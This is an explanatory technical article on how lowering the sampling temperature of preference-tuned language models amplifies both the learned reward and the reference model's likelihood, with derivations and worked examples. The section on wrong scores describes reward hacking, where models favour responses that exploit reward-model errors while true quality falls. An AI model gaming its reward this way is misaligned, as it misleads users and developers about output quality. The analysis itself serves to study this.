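# Lowering the sampling temperature of preference-tuned language models as reward amplification

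## Temperature, preference tuning and two ways of selecting a response

A large language model takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Temperature is a setting applied when drawing from those probabilities. A low temperature concentrates the draws on the most probable continuations, and a high one spreads them out. Preference tuning is a stage of training that changes the model's probabilities so that responses people like become more probable.

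Anyone who lowers the temperature of a chat assistant is combining low-temperature sampling with preference tuning. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) gives the usual account of a low temperature, that it makes a model "more confident and conservative". For a model that only imitates human writing, "conservative" means closer to what people would most probably write. The meaning is much less clear when a model's probabilities already reflect a score for quality.

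### What temperature does to a distribution

The model generates text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives probabilities. The decoding program draws one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text. This repeats until the program draws a marker that ends the response. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. Long responses therefore have tiny probabilities even when every token is likely. For example, a response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of less than one in a billion.

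Sampling at temperature T divides every logit by T before the softmax, which is the same as raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they sum to one. Suppose a model continues "The capital of Australia is" with Canberra at 0.6, Sydney at 0.3 and Melbourne at 0.1. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the values become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing them by their sum, 0.46, gives the third row below.

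| Temperature | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.06 | under 0.01 |

Lowering the temperature changes the odds between tokens but not their ranking. Canberra is twice as likely as Sydney at T = 1 and four times as likely at T = 0.5, while its odds against Melbourne rise from 6 to 1 to 36 to 1. As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the top token, and decoding becomes "greedy". Ordinary decoding applies the temperature to each next-token distribution in turn (token-level temperature). Applying the exponent once to the probabilities of complete responses (sequence-level temperature) gives somewhat different results but is easier to reason about.

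People use quite different temperatures for different tasks. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* used 0.7 to generate training responses, 0.25 in testing and 0.05 for the GPT-4 judge. Users can no longer set the temperature of some recent commercial models. OpenRouter, a company that resells access to models, documents that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting. A table on OpenAI's user forum, in the thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, shows that reasoning models generally don't accept such parameters, with an exception for GPT-5.2 when its reasoning effort is "none". The developer of such a model still has to decode it somehow, so the developer now chooses the temperature instead of the user.

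### How preference tuning changes the probabilities

Language models are first trained to predict human-written text. A model with only this training is a pure imitator, and its probabilities estimate how often human writers would produce each continuation. It makes an awkward assistant because it treats an instruction as text to continue (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Llama 3.1 405B Base is prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with the full range of later training, answers in two sentences and stops.

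Between pretraining and preference tuning, developers usually apply supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on prediction, using examples of good answers. The resulting model normally serves as the reference model, π_ref, against which developers measure how far preference tuning has moved the model. The reference model is a pure imitator only in a loose sense, because it imitates either people answering questions well or another model, depending on which wrote the examples.

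The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People see pairs of responses to a prompt x and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to assign each response y a score r(x, y) that predicts these choices, usually under the Bradley–Terry assumption that the probability of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two scores. The developer then trains the language model, π, to maximize

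E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the expectation runs over responses drawn from π. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over those same responses; it is zero when the two models agree and grows as π favours things that the reference model finds improbable. The KL coefficient β sets the price of that departure.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that without the penalty, the best possible model puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, even if the reward and exploration are perfect. The blog version of their paper, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, shows samples from a model that earned a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris". The model ended up repeating the word as often as it could, even though one mention earned the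 full reward. The penalty also keeps the model in the region where the reward model is accurate, according to *Direct Preference Optimization* by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023).

The objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. For a fixed prompt, define

π_tilt(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π_tilt(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for r in the objective cancels the π_ref terms and leaves

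β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_tilt).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π_tilt, so π_tilt is the unique optimum. Lambert calls it the "reward-tilted reference" in *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training; a shorter name is the tilted policy. It is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. If one response's reward is higher than another's by β, its odds against the other are e times higher (about 2.7) than under the reference model. With a gap of 0.5 and β = 0.1, the factor is about 148. A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, whatever its reward.

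Korbak and colleagues, among others, call β a "temperature". The name is natural, since β divides the reward just as T divides the logits, but the two can be confused. The developer fixes β during training, and it divides only the reward, whereas T is chosen by whoever runs the finished model and acts on the product of both factors.

### Reaching the same target without a reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues built direct preference optimization (DPO) on the equation just used, which expresses the reward through the tilted policy. The Bradley–Terry assumption involves only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term β log Z, which would take far too much computation, cancels. This leaves a formula for the probability that people prefer one response to another, written entirely in terms of the tuned model and the reference model. Training adjusts the tuned model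 until the formula fits the recorded choices, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. In their experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat RLHF on sentiment control, summarization and single-turn dialogue.

The same rearrangement defines a quantity that is useful well beyond DPO. For a tuned model π, the implicit reward is

β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

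the reward for which π would be the ideal result. As *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) notes, it can be computed from any policy, and it leaves open only a constant for each prompt, which drops out of every comparison between responses. Its scale means nothing without β, since doubling both the reward and β leaves the optimal policy where it was.

Every tuned model, even one whose tuning went badly wrong, is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward, as long as it gives no probability to responses that the reference model rules out. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes that this identity does not imply that training maximized any fixed reward. The implicit reward measures how tuning changed the reference model. Other evidence is needed to check whether that change matches what the human raters wanted.

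There are several reasons why it might not. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm most associated with RLHF, is only an approximate optimizer, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). Lambert describes how DPO often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected response, though it lowers the preferred one less, so probability may shift to responses that nobody compared. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) says that the two methods share a target only under certain conditions. Some recent recipes have no KL penalty. Lambert's lecture lists GLM-5, the Kimi models from K2 to K3, and his own group's TMax, an agent for working in a computer terminal. In TMax, a small penalty made collapse less severe but also lowered reward. For a model trained without the penalty, the tilted policy is at best a description after the fact.

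### A request for typical responses, or for good ones?

Lowering the temperature of a pure imitator favours whatever human writers would most probably have written, which need not be true or good. If more people wrote that Australia's capital is Sydney than Canberra, a lower temperature would make the model give the wrong answer more often. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues mention that a useful model should know about a misconception shared by half of all people, but should not repeat it in half its answers. Greedy decoding of an imitator picks whichever answer is more common.

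A low temperature can make a model better at predicting individual people's answers but worse at reproducing how answers vary across a population. In *Using LLMs to Model the Beliefs and Preferences of Targeted Populations* (2024), a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for this purpose had its lowest error on individuals under greedy decoding, but raising the temperature tended to bring the spread of its answers closer to the population's. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) draws a related distinction for factual questions. A model that is 70 percent sure of an answer does best by always giving it, although giving it 70 percent of the time would reflect its confidence more accurately.

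Likelihood-based selection means choosing responses because an imitative model assigns them high probability. Utility-based selection means choosing them because they score highly on a reward, regardless of that probability. The distinction goes back to one that Korbak and colleagues draw between a generative model, which is meant to capture a varied distribution, and a policy, which is meant to pick the best action.

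A preference-tuned model mixes the two from the start. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) writes the KL penalty as two separate terms, one that rewards responses the reference model finds likely and one that rewards variety. Training with the penalty therefore pushes towards high scores and likely text at once, and the final probabilities do not show which of the two made a response probable. Suppose response A, an ordinary thing for a person to write, has probability 0.04 under the reference model and a reward that leaves it there, before rescaling by Z. Response B, which people hardly ever write, has probability 0.0001 but a reward higher by about 6β, which multiplies its odds by 400. In the tuned model A and B are equally probable. They remain so at every sequence-level temperature, and when a lower temperature raises A's probability at the expense of less probable responses,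 it raises B's by the same factor.

B may be what the developer wanted. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues want a coding assistant to draw on the rare, high-quality code in its training data rather than on common mistakes, so they want responses like B. But B may also result from an error in the reward model, or it may persuade raters without being correct.

The difference matters for safety because one argument for sampling from imitative models is that their outputs are ordinary human ones. If one human answer in a million would do serious damage, an accurate imitator produces such an answer about once in a million draws. Selecting by score does not provide this assurance, because a very rare response can score very well. Imitation provides only modest assurance, since people write plenty of falsehood and abuse and base models reproduce it, but this assurance does not depend on anyone having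 specified the right reward.

People disagree about how much it matters to stay close to the original distribution. In the comments on *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, one reader argues that a model should often settle on a single output, the one that "looks best in light of its beliefs", and that staying close to the original distribution is more of a hack than a principle. Another replies that it is very important for the tuned model to remain a conditioned version of the original, because feedback on something like telling the truth may never be good enough to optimize hard. The disagreement is mostly about how far to trust the reward. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) leans towards the second reader's view and argues that maximizing the reward without limit is not the aim for the kinds of behaviour people usually want from RLHF.

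Anyone setting a temperature for such a model needs to know whether lowering it will raise the reward, how much of the change comes from the reward and how much from likelihood alone, and whether the outputs are still ones a person might ordinarily have written. Greedy decoding gives a single fixed output without further training. Whether that output resembles A or B depends on how strongly the reward is weighted relative to the reference model's probabilities, and on how lowering the temperature changes that balance.

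## What a lower temperature does to an ideal preference-tuned model

Suppose that preference tuning worked perfectly, so that the tuned model is the tilted policy, π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z. To sample it at a sequence-level temperature T, one raises the whole expression to the power 1/T and rescales. Z has the same value for every response to a prompt, so it cancels, which leaves

π_T(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1/T) × exp(r(y)/(βT))

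where ∝ means "equal up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one".

A lower temperature acts on both factors. At T = 0.5 it squares the reward factor, just as halving β would, but it also squares the reference model's probability. The log odds between two responses, y and y′, show how the two effects combine:

log(π_T(y)/π_T(y′)) = (1/T) × [log(π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)) + (r(y) − r(y′))/β]

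The temperature scales the whole bracket, so one unit of reward is worth 1/β units of log-likelihood whatever the value of T. With β = 0.1, a response that scores one unit higher than another can be about 22,000 (e^10) times less probable under the reference model and still be just as likely to be sampled, both at T = 1 and at T = 0.1.

Real tuning is never perfect, but the same formula holds exactly for any tuned model, with the implicit reward in place of r.

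### Temperature as the price of entropy

The sharpened model is also the exact solution of an optimization problem, which shows more clearly what the temperature changes. The entropy of a model, H(π) = −E[log π(y)], measures how widely it spreads its probability. The KL penalty contains an entropy term and a likelihood term, so the training objective from the previous section is the same as

E[r] + β E[log π_ref] + β H(π).

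The model sampled at temperature T maximizes

E[r] + β E[log π_ref] + βT H(π).

The proof for the tilted policy carries over. With Z_T as the new rescaling constant, the objective equals

βT log Z_T − βT KL(π ‖ π_T),

which is largest when π equals π_T.

T appears only in front of the entropy. A unit of entropy counts as much as β units of reward at T = 1, and half as much at T = 0.5. The reward and the log-likelihood keep the coefficients they had during training. As T approaches zero, the entropy term vanishes, and all the probability goes to the response with the highest value of r(y) + β log π_ref(y).

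Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, reached the same result from the opposite direction. They wanted tuned models to give more varied answers, so they split the KL penalty during training and gave each part its own coefficient. Their α multiplies the entropy, and their β multiplies the cross-entropy, which is −E[log π_ref]. The best policy for this objective is

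π_ref(y)^(β/α) × exp(r(y)/α), rescaled,

which is the ordinary DPO policy raised to the power β/α. They call the ratio α/β a "global temperature". Setting α = βT gives the formula for π_T. Some signs in their written proof are wrong, but the final formula is right. In the ideal case, then, a developer could build a temperature of 0.5 into a model by training it with an entropy coefficient half as large as the cross-entropy coefficient. Slocum and colleagues used ratios of 1 and above, since they were after variety.

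One can also keep the KL penalty whole and change the reward. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, show that adding the reference model's log-likelihood to the reward has the same effect as changing the reference model's temperature. In the notation used here, the sharpened model maximizes

E[r + β(1 − T) log π_ref] − βT KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Halving the temperature is therefore equivalent to retraining with half the KL coefficient and an altered reward, which adds a bonus for text that is likely under the reference model. Because of this bonus, lowering the temperature is not the same as simply doing more RLHF.

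Tomihari and Sato (2026) prove in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* that sharpening any model at the sequence level, including a preference-tuned one, gives the same distribution as KL-regularized reinforcement learning with the model's own log-likelihood as the reward. A temperature of 0.5 corresponds to a KL coefficient of 1, and a temperature of 0.25 to a coefficient of one third. The log-likelihood of an ideal preference-tuned model is log π_ref + r/β, minus a constant. Sharpening it therefore rewards the same mixture of typicality and score that its training produced, whereas sharpening a pure imitator rewards only typicality.

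### An example with three responses

In a simple example, a prompt has only three possible responses and β = 1. Response A is what people usually write, and it scores 0. Response B is less common and scores 1.5. Response C is rare and scores 3. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05.

Tuning multiplies these by 1, by e^1.5 (about 4.48) and by e^3 (about 20.1). The results are 0.70, 1.12 and 1.00, and dividing them by their sum gives the row for T = 1 below. Each later row comes from raising these three results to the power 1/T and then dividing by their new sum.

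| Model | A | B | C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| Tuned, T = 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 1.66 |
| Tuned, T = 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.78 |
| Tuned, T = 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 1.91 |
| Tuned, T = 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 1.86 |
| Tuned, T → 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.50 |

As the temperature falls, expected reward rises to a peak of about 1.94 near T = 0.18, then drops below its starting value. It rises at first because A, which has the lowest score, loses most of its probability early. That leaves mainly B and C, with B starting slightly ahead (1.12 against 1.00). Lowering the temperature further widens B's lead, which reduces expected reward because C has twice the reward of B. Greedy decoding of complete responses, the T → 0 limit, always produces B and gets less reward than ordinary sampling.

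B wins at the limit because C's extra 1.5 units of reward do not quite make up for its being five times less probable, a penalty of 1.61 units at β = 1. With other values of β the limit can be different: C wins below about 0.93, B wins from there up to about 1.46, and A wins above that. A user who sets a very low temperature therefore commits the model to one response, but the β that the developer fixed during training determines which one.

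### When expected reward rises

A general rule lies behind the rise and fall in the table. Write s for 1/T, so that a lower temperature means a larger s. The sharpened model gives each response a probability proportional to exp(s × log π_tilt(y)). When s grows slightly, a response gains probability if its log-likelihood under the tuned model is above the current average, and loses it otherwise. The rate of change is

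π_T(y) × (log π_tilt(y) − E[log π_tilt]).

Multiplying this by the reward and adding up over all responses gives the covariance between the reward and the tuned model's log-likelihood. Tomihari and Sato prove this relation for any reward and any starting model. For the ideal tuned model, log π_tilt is log π_ref + r/β minus a constant, so

dE[r]/d(1/T) = Var(r)/β + Cov(r, log π_ref),

with the variance and the covariance both taken under π_T.

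The variance term is never negative, and it's larger when β is small. The covariance term is negative when higher-reward responses tend to be less likely under the reference model. Lowering the temperature raises expected reward as long as the sum of the two terms is positive. To check this condition, fit a straight line to the model's current responses, with reward on the horizontal axis and reference log-likelihood on the vertical one. The condition holds if the line falls by less than 1/β per unit of reward.

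In the example at T = 1, the variance term is 1.33 and the covariance is −1.19, so expected reward rises at a rate of 0.14 as the temperature is lowered. At T = 0.1, the terms are 0.44 and −0.47, so lowering the temperature further reduces expected reward. Both terms change with the temperature because it affects which responses have appreciable probability. A positive sum at T = 1 guarantees an improvement only for small reductions, so someone who plans to sample at 0.2 has to check that the sum stays positive from 1 down to 0.2.

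A simpler sufficient condition is that the standard deviation of r, divided by β, is at least as large as the standard deviation of log π_ref. Expected reward then cannot fall, because a covariance can't be larger in size than the product of the two standard deviations. With β = 0.1 and a reward standard deviation of 1, the threshold is 10 units of log-likelihood. The standard deviation of log π_ref may well stay below this for short answers, but it can easily exceed it for long ones, because log-likelihood adds up over tokens. For example, two responses of 200 tokens, one averaging a probability of 0.9 per token and the other 0.8, differ by about 24 units.

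If expected reward falls as the temperature drops, expected log-likelihood under the reference model must rise enough to compensate, because the sum E[r] + β E[log π_ref] never decreases. This follows from replacing the reward in the covariance with the tuned model's own log-likelihood, which turns the covariance into a variance, and a variance is never negative. Between T = 0.25 and the zero-temperature limit, the example loses 0.41 units of reward and gains 0.49 units of log-likelihood.

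Tomihari and Sato tested the covariance rule on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics, using 500 competition problems. They created artificial rewards whose correlation with the model's log-likelihood ranged from positive to negative, then sharpened the model with an approximate sequence-level sampler. The gain in reward was roughly proportional to the covariance. With correctness as the reward, sharpening at T = 0.25 raised accuracy from 51 to 71 percent. As a control, they sharpened a network with random weights, whose likelihoods are unrelated to correctness. Its log-likelihood rose, but its accuracy stayed at zero.

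These results support the general rule, but the experiments measured average log-likelihood per token, whereas the theorem uses the total for the whole response. They also used a base model, so they did not test the split into a variance term and a covariance term, which is specific to preference tuning.

### Why a smaller KL coefficient behaves differently

Training with a smaller β and sampling at T = 1 strengthens the reward without strengthening the reference model's preferences. The corresponding rate of change, under the tilted policy, is

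dE[r]/d(1/β) = Var(r),

which has no covariance term and so is never negative.

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a way to prove this without calculus. For two tilted policies with the same reference model and reward but different values of β, the paper's identity implies that the sum of the KL divergences in both directions equals the difference in 1/β times the difference in expected reward. KL divergences are never negative, so the policy with the larger 1/β must have at least as much expected reward as the other. This holds however the reference model's probabilities relate to the scores.

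In the table below for the three-response example, the last column rises steadily, unlike the one next to it. The left-hand column gives T in the first two cases and β in the third.

| Value of T or β | Reference model at T | Tuned model (β = 1) at T | Model trained with this β, at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.78 | 2.63 |
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 1.91 | 2.98 |
| 0.1 | under 0.01 | 1.86 | 3.00 |
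| Limit at 0 | 0 (always A) | 1.50 (always B) | 3.00 (always C) |

In this example, as the sampling temperature approaches zero, the reference model produces only the response that people write most often. As β approaches zero, the tuned model produces only the highest-scoring response to which the reference model gives nonzero probability. Lowering the tuned model's temperature toward zero instead leads to a third response, although with other numbers it could lead to either of the first two.

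Wang and colleagues obtain the two outer limits by treating the exponent on the reference model and the weight on the reward as separate settings. The result is pure reward maximization only if the reward weight grows without limit while the exponent stays fixed, and the reference model's most likely response only in the reverse case. Lowering the temperature increases both settings in a fixed ratio, so neither becomes negligible compared with the other.

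*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about small β. It compares two policies by their distance from the ideal one and shows that, as β shrinks, any advantage in expected reward eventually outweighs any difference in closeness to the base model. Lowering a tuned model's temperature cannot have this effect, because it leaves the exchange rate inside the bracket unchanged.

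The two settings also treat ties differently. If several responses share the highest reward, the ideal policy keeps all of them as β approaches zero, in the proportions the reference model gives them. Lowering the temperature towards zero keeps only the most likely one. If a math problem has twenty correct solutions that all score 1, the first limit keeps all twenty and the second keeps one. However, actual training with a small β may not preserve this variety. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* makes the qualitative prediction that if the network cannot represent the ideal policy, a small β tends to push training towards ever fewer valid outputs.

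### When the score is wrong, or the prompts differ

Everything so far concerns the learned reward, or proxy reward, which stands in for a gold reward that measures what people actually wanted. The covariance rule works for a gold reward g as well, and gives

dE[g]/d(1/T) = Cov(g, r)/β + Cov(g, log π_ref).

Neither term has a guaranteed sign. A smaller β doesn't guarantee an improvement either, because its effect on the gold reward is Cov(g, r), which turns negative if most of the highest-scoring responses exploit errors in the reward model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical pattern. As the tilt towards the proxy reward grows, the gold reward first rises and then falls, while the proxy reward keeps rising.

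A lower temperature and a smaller β can move the gold reward in opposite directions. Suppose that C's score of 3 is a mistake and its gold reward is 0, while the scores of A and B are correct. Expected gold reward is then 1.5 times the probability of B, which is 0.59 at T = 1 and β = 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.25 raises it to 0.83, and greedy decoding raises it to 1.5. Lowering β to 0.25 while keeping T = 1 cuts it to 0.02. The weight on likelihood protects the model from the reward error here because the response with the inflated score is also rare, but it would not do so if B had the inflated score.

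The formulas also apply to one prompt at a time, and an average over many prompts can behave differently from each of them. In the workshop version of their paper, Wang and colleagues describe a case with two questions, each with two possible answers, where the average reward peaks at an intermediate sharpness. For example, suppose that at T = 1 a model answers the first question correctly with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.4, for an average accuracy of 65 percent. Lowering the temperature raises the first probability and reduces the second. The average rises to about 66 percent near T = 0.7, then declines to 50 percent, when the model is always right on the first question and always wrong on the second.

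The temperature with the best average score may therefore not be the best one for any single prompt. Here, the best temperature would be zero for the first question and very high for the second.

### How much training has already amplified

How much this matters in practice depends on how concentrated the tuned model is before the temperature is changed. Slocum and colleagues worked out the ideal case for raters who disagree. If a share p of raters prefers response y to response y′, then under the Bradley–Terry assumption the reward model learns a score difference equal to the log odds of that preference, log(p/(1 − p)). The ideal policy therefore gives y a probability proportional to π_ref(y) × p^(1/β).

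Slocum and colleagues put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. At β = 0.1, training raises the preference odds to the tenth power. If 80 percent of raters prefer y and the reference model gives the two responses equal probability, training turns odds of 4 to 1 into about a million to 1. The tuned model then produces y about 99.9999 percent of the time at T = 1. That figure is calculated from the formula, not measured, and real training may stop well short of it. But if it is even roughly right, lowering the temperature changes almost nothing. Halving it raises the odds to about a trillion to 1, a difference no user would notice.

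When the preference between two responses is closer to even, the ideal probability of the preferred one is further below 1, which leaves more room for a lower temperature to raise it. The table shows the ideal probability of y at β = 0.1, again for two responses that are equally likely under the reference model.

| Raters who prefer y | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 60% | 69% | 83% |
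| 55% | 88% | 98% | 99.97% |
| 60% | 98% | 99.97% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

At β = 0.01 even the 51 percent majority would get 98 percent of the responses at T = 1.

The reference model can also leave the tuned model nearly undecided between two responses when raters clearly prefer one. If y is a million times less likely than y′ under the reference model, the tuned model gives them about equal probability at β = 0.1, even though 80 percent of raters prefer y. A lower temperature has its largest effect when the tuned model only slightly favors one response, either because raters were split or because the score and the reference likelihood favor different responses.

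Small errors in the learned reward also matter most when two responses are almost equally preferred. A 51–49 preference and a 49–51 one differ by only 0.08 units of reward, so an error of that size reverses which response is preferred. A low temperature then makes the model strongly favour the wrong one.

Whether the amplification is harmful depends on why raters disagree. Slocum and colleagues imagine asking for the best way to reduce income inequality when four policies have 55, 20, 15 and 10 percent support. If the reference model gives all four equal probability, the ideal tuned model at β = 0.1 names the most popular one over 99.99 percent of the time, which badly misrepresents the range of opinion. They also point out that disagreement may be error. In the HH-RLHF dataset, which they used for training, raters disagreed 37 percent of the time, and researchers attribute much of that to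 noise. When disagreement is error, exaggerating the majority preference removes mistakes, as a majority vote would.

Reducing the odds from a million to one to the raters' own 4 to 1 would require a sequence-level temperature of 1/β, which is 10 here. This would also flatten the reference model's probabilities by the same power, so a response that is a million times less likely than another under that model would become only about four times less likely. Slocum and colleagues trained models at global temperatures as high as 11 to see how much variety they could recover before quality suffered.

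## Checking whether a trained model fits the formula

The formula for a sharpened model holds for every tuned model when the implicit reward replaces r, even if training went badly. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues prove a token-level version, in which any language model is optimal for some token-level reward, though that reward "may not be smooth or well-behaved". So the formula alone can't show that lowering the temperature amplifies the reward the developer trained on. Whether it does depends on how closely the implicit reward follows the one used in training.

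The implicit reward is r + e, where r is the score the developer wanted to raise and e is the training error. Lowering the temperature multiplies both by the same factor. For example, two summaries might have the same score and the same probability under the reference model, but training error might give one of them an extra half unit of implicit reward because it opens with a stock phrase. With β = 0.1, the odds in favour of that summary are 148 to 1 at T = 1 and about 22,000 to 1 at T = 0.5.

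The error also changes the condition for expected reward to rise, which becomes

dE[r]/d(1/T) = (Var(r) + Cov(r, e))/β + Cov(r, log π_ref).

Without training error, the first term is never negative. With training error, it is zero if the log-ratio, log(π/π_ref), is unrelated to the score, and negative if the log-ratio tends to fall as the score rises.

### Reinforcement learning that stops early

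Reinforcement learning moves a model from the reference model towards the tilted policy, but developers usually stop training before it gets there. In the mildest case, the log-ratio is too small but still proportional to the reward, so the model is a tilted policy with a larger β than the developer set. If training used β = 0.1 but stopped when the log-ratios were a third of their ideal size, the model behaves as if β were 0.3. One unit of reward then offsets 3.3 units of log-likelihood instead of 10.

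The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes RLHF experiments in which reward grew roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model. This suggests that most of the training was a small perturbation of that model. It doesn't show that the model moved in the direction of the reward, because any small, smooth change to a model produces the same linear relationship. The reward changes in proportion to the size of the step, and the KL divergence in proportion to its square.

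The slope is more informative. For small changes to the model on one prompt,

gain in reward ≈ ρ × sd(r) × √(2 KL)

where ρ is the correlation between log-ratio and reward across responses and sd(r) is the standard deviation of the reward. With sd(r) = 1 and a KL divergence of 0.5, a model that follows the reward perfectly gains about one unit. A gain of 0.25 at the same divergence would mean that most of the change went into something other than the reward.

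### What DPO learns from a limited set of pairs

For DPO, r is the reward implied by people's preferences. If those preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the data are unlimited, and the network is flexible enough, the tilted policy minimizes DPO's loss. RLHF has the same target.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* claims that the two methods share an objective only under a further condition. For every pair in the data, with y_w the preferred response and y_l the rejected one, it requires

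log(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)) > −(r(y_w) − r(y_l))/β.

The claim looks too strong, because the paper's own equations give both methods the same optimum whenever the preference probabilities are exact, whether or not the inequality holds. The inequality determines whether that shared optimum makes the preferred response more probable than the rejected one.

Lowering the temperature can make the response that most raters rejected even more likely. If 80 percent of raters prefer y_w and β = 0.1, the reward favours y_w by 13.9 units of log-likelihood. If the reference model favours y_l by 20 units, the ideal tuned model still favours y_l by about 6, or roughly 460 to 1. At T = 0.5, those odds rise to over 200,000 to 1. A model can also still favour y_l because training stopped too soon. DPO's loss falls as soon as the model favours y_w more than the reference model did, even if it still favours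 y_l overall, and each pair's weight in the gradient shrinks as its loss falls.

Real data add further errors. Matching the pairs determines the whole distribution only if, for each prompt, the comparisons connect all the responses, directly or through others. If a prompt has a single labelled pair, that pair fixes one difference between log-ratios, and the model generalizes from other prompts to set the log-ratios of all other responses. A single label also makes an 80–20 preference look like a 100–0 one, and the loss on that pair keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios grows. The same paper cites a 2024 analysis by Fisch and colleagues, who found that DPO's implicit rewards tend towards infinite size and that even preferred responses can end up with almost no probability.

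Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection to DPO in *Explicit Preference Optimization*. Suppose the reference model already answers some prompts in exactly the proportions that people prefer. Moving the model away from the reference can nearly always lower DPO's loss further, so training makes the model worse on those prompts while improving it on others. They prove that a broad family of related losses shares this trade-off. The objection also applies to the tilted policy, because a KL penalty doesn't keep the model at its reference on prompts whose answers differ in reward. If the reference model already produces one answer over another at odds of 4 to 1, matching raters' preferences, ideal tuning with β = 1 raises the odds to 16 to 1, and sampling the tuned model at T = 0.5 raises them to 256 to 1.

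*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on what kind of errors the log-ratio contains. The researchers trained each of six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, in two ways on the same preference data. One version computed its reward from the log-ratio and the other from an added output layer, as ordinary reward models do. The log-ratio was usually worse at ranking paraphrased or translated responses, but it did as well or better on mathematics and code, which were new subjects for both versions.

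Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness to the log-ratio's dependence on particular tokens. Training that raises one response's implicit reward may not change, or may even lower, the implicit reward of another response with the same meaning. Two wordings of the same answer can therefore have quite different log-ratios, and a lower temperature favours one of them for no reason a rater would recognize.

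*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle varied preferences, reports a similar result. The log-ratio of Tülu 3 8B after DPO scored an average of 55.4, against 70.0 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a conventional reward model. The two models also differ in training data and much else, so the gap can't be attributed to the log-ratio alone.

One proposed explanation, which *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) repeats, is that DPO is harder because the model must learn to produce good responses, not just recognize them. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Their implicit reward model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3 percent accuracy, slightly better than a conventional reward model, but did not generate a single correct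 route. A log-ratio can thus rank responses almost perfectly even when every response the model generates is wrong. Lowering the temperature to zero would help such a model only if its most probable response were already a correct route.

### Several stages of tuning, and the choice of reference

Many current models go through more than one kind of tuning. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model family whose reasoning version was trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as comparing a mathematical answer with the correct one or running a program against tests. Each stage adds its own log-ratio to the pretrained model's log-likelihood, so a low temperature multiplies the preferences from every stage.

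The table gives an invented example with two responses, y and y′. It shows the log odds of y over y′ after each stage. A negative number means the model is more likely to produce y′ than y.

| Model | Change in this stage | Log odds at T = 1 | Log odds at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | – | −8 | −16 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | +5 | −3 | −6 |
| After DPO | +2 | −1 | −2 |
| After RLVR | +3 | +2 | +4 |

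A lower temperature favours y′ in the first three models and y in the last one, even though every stage made y more likely relative to y′.

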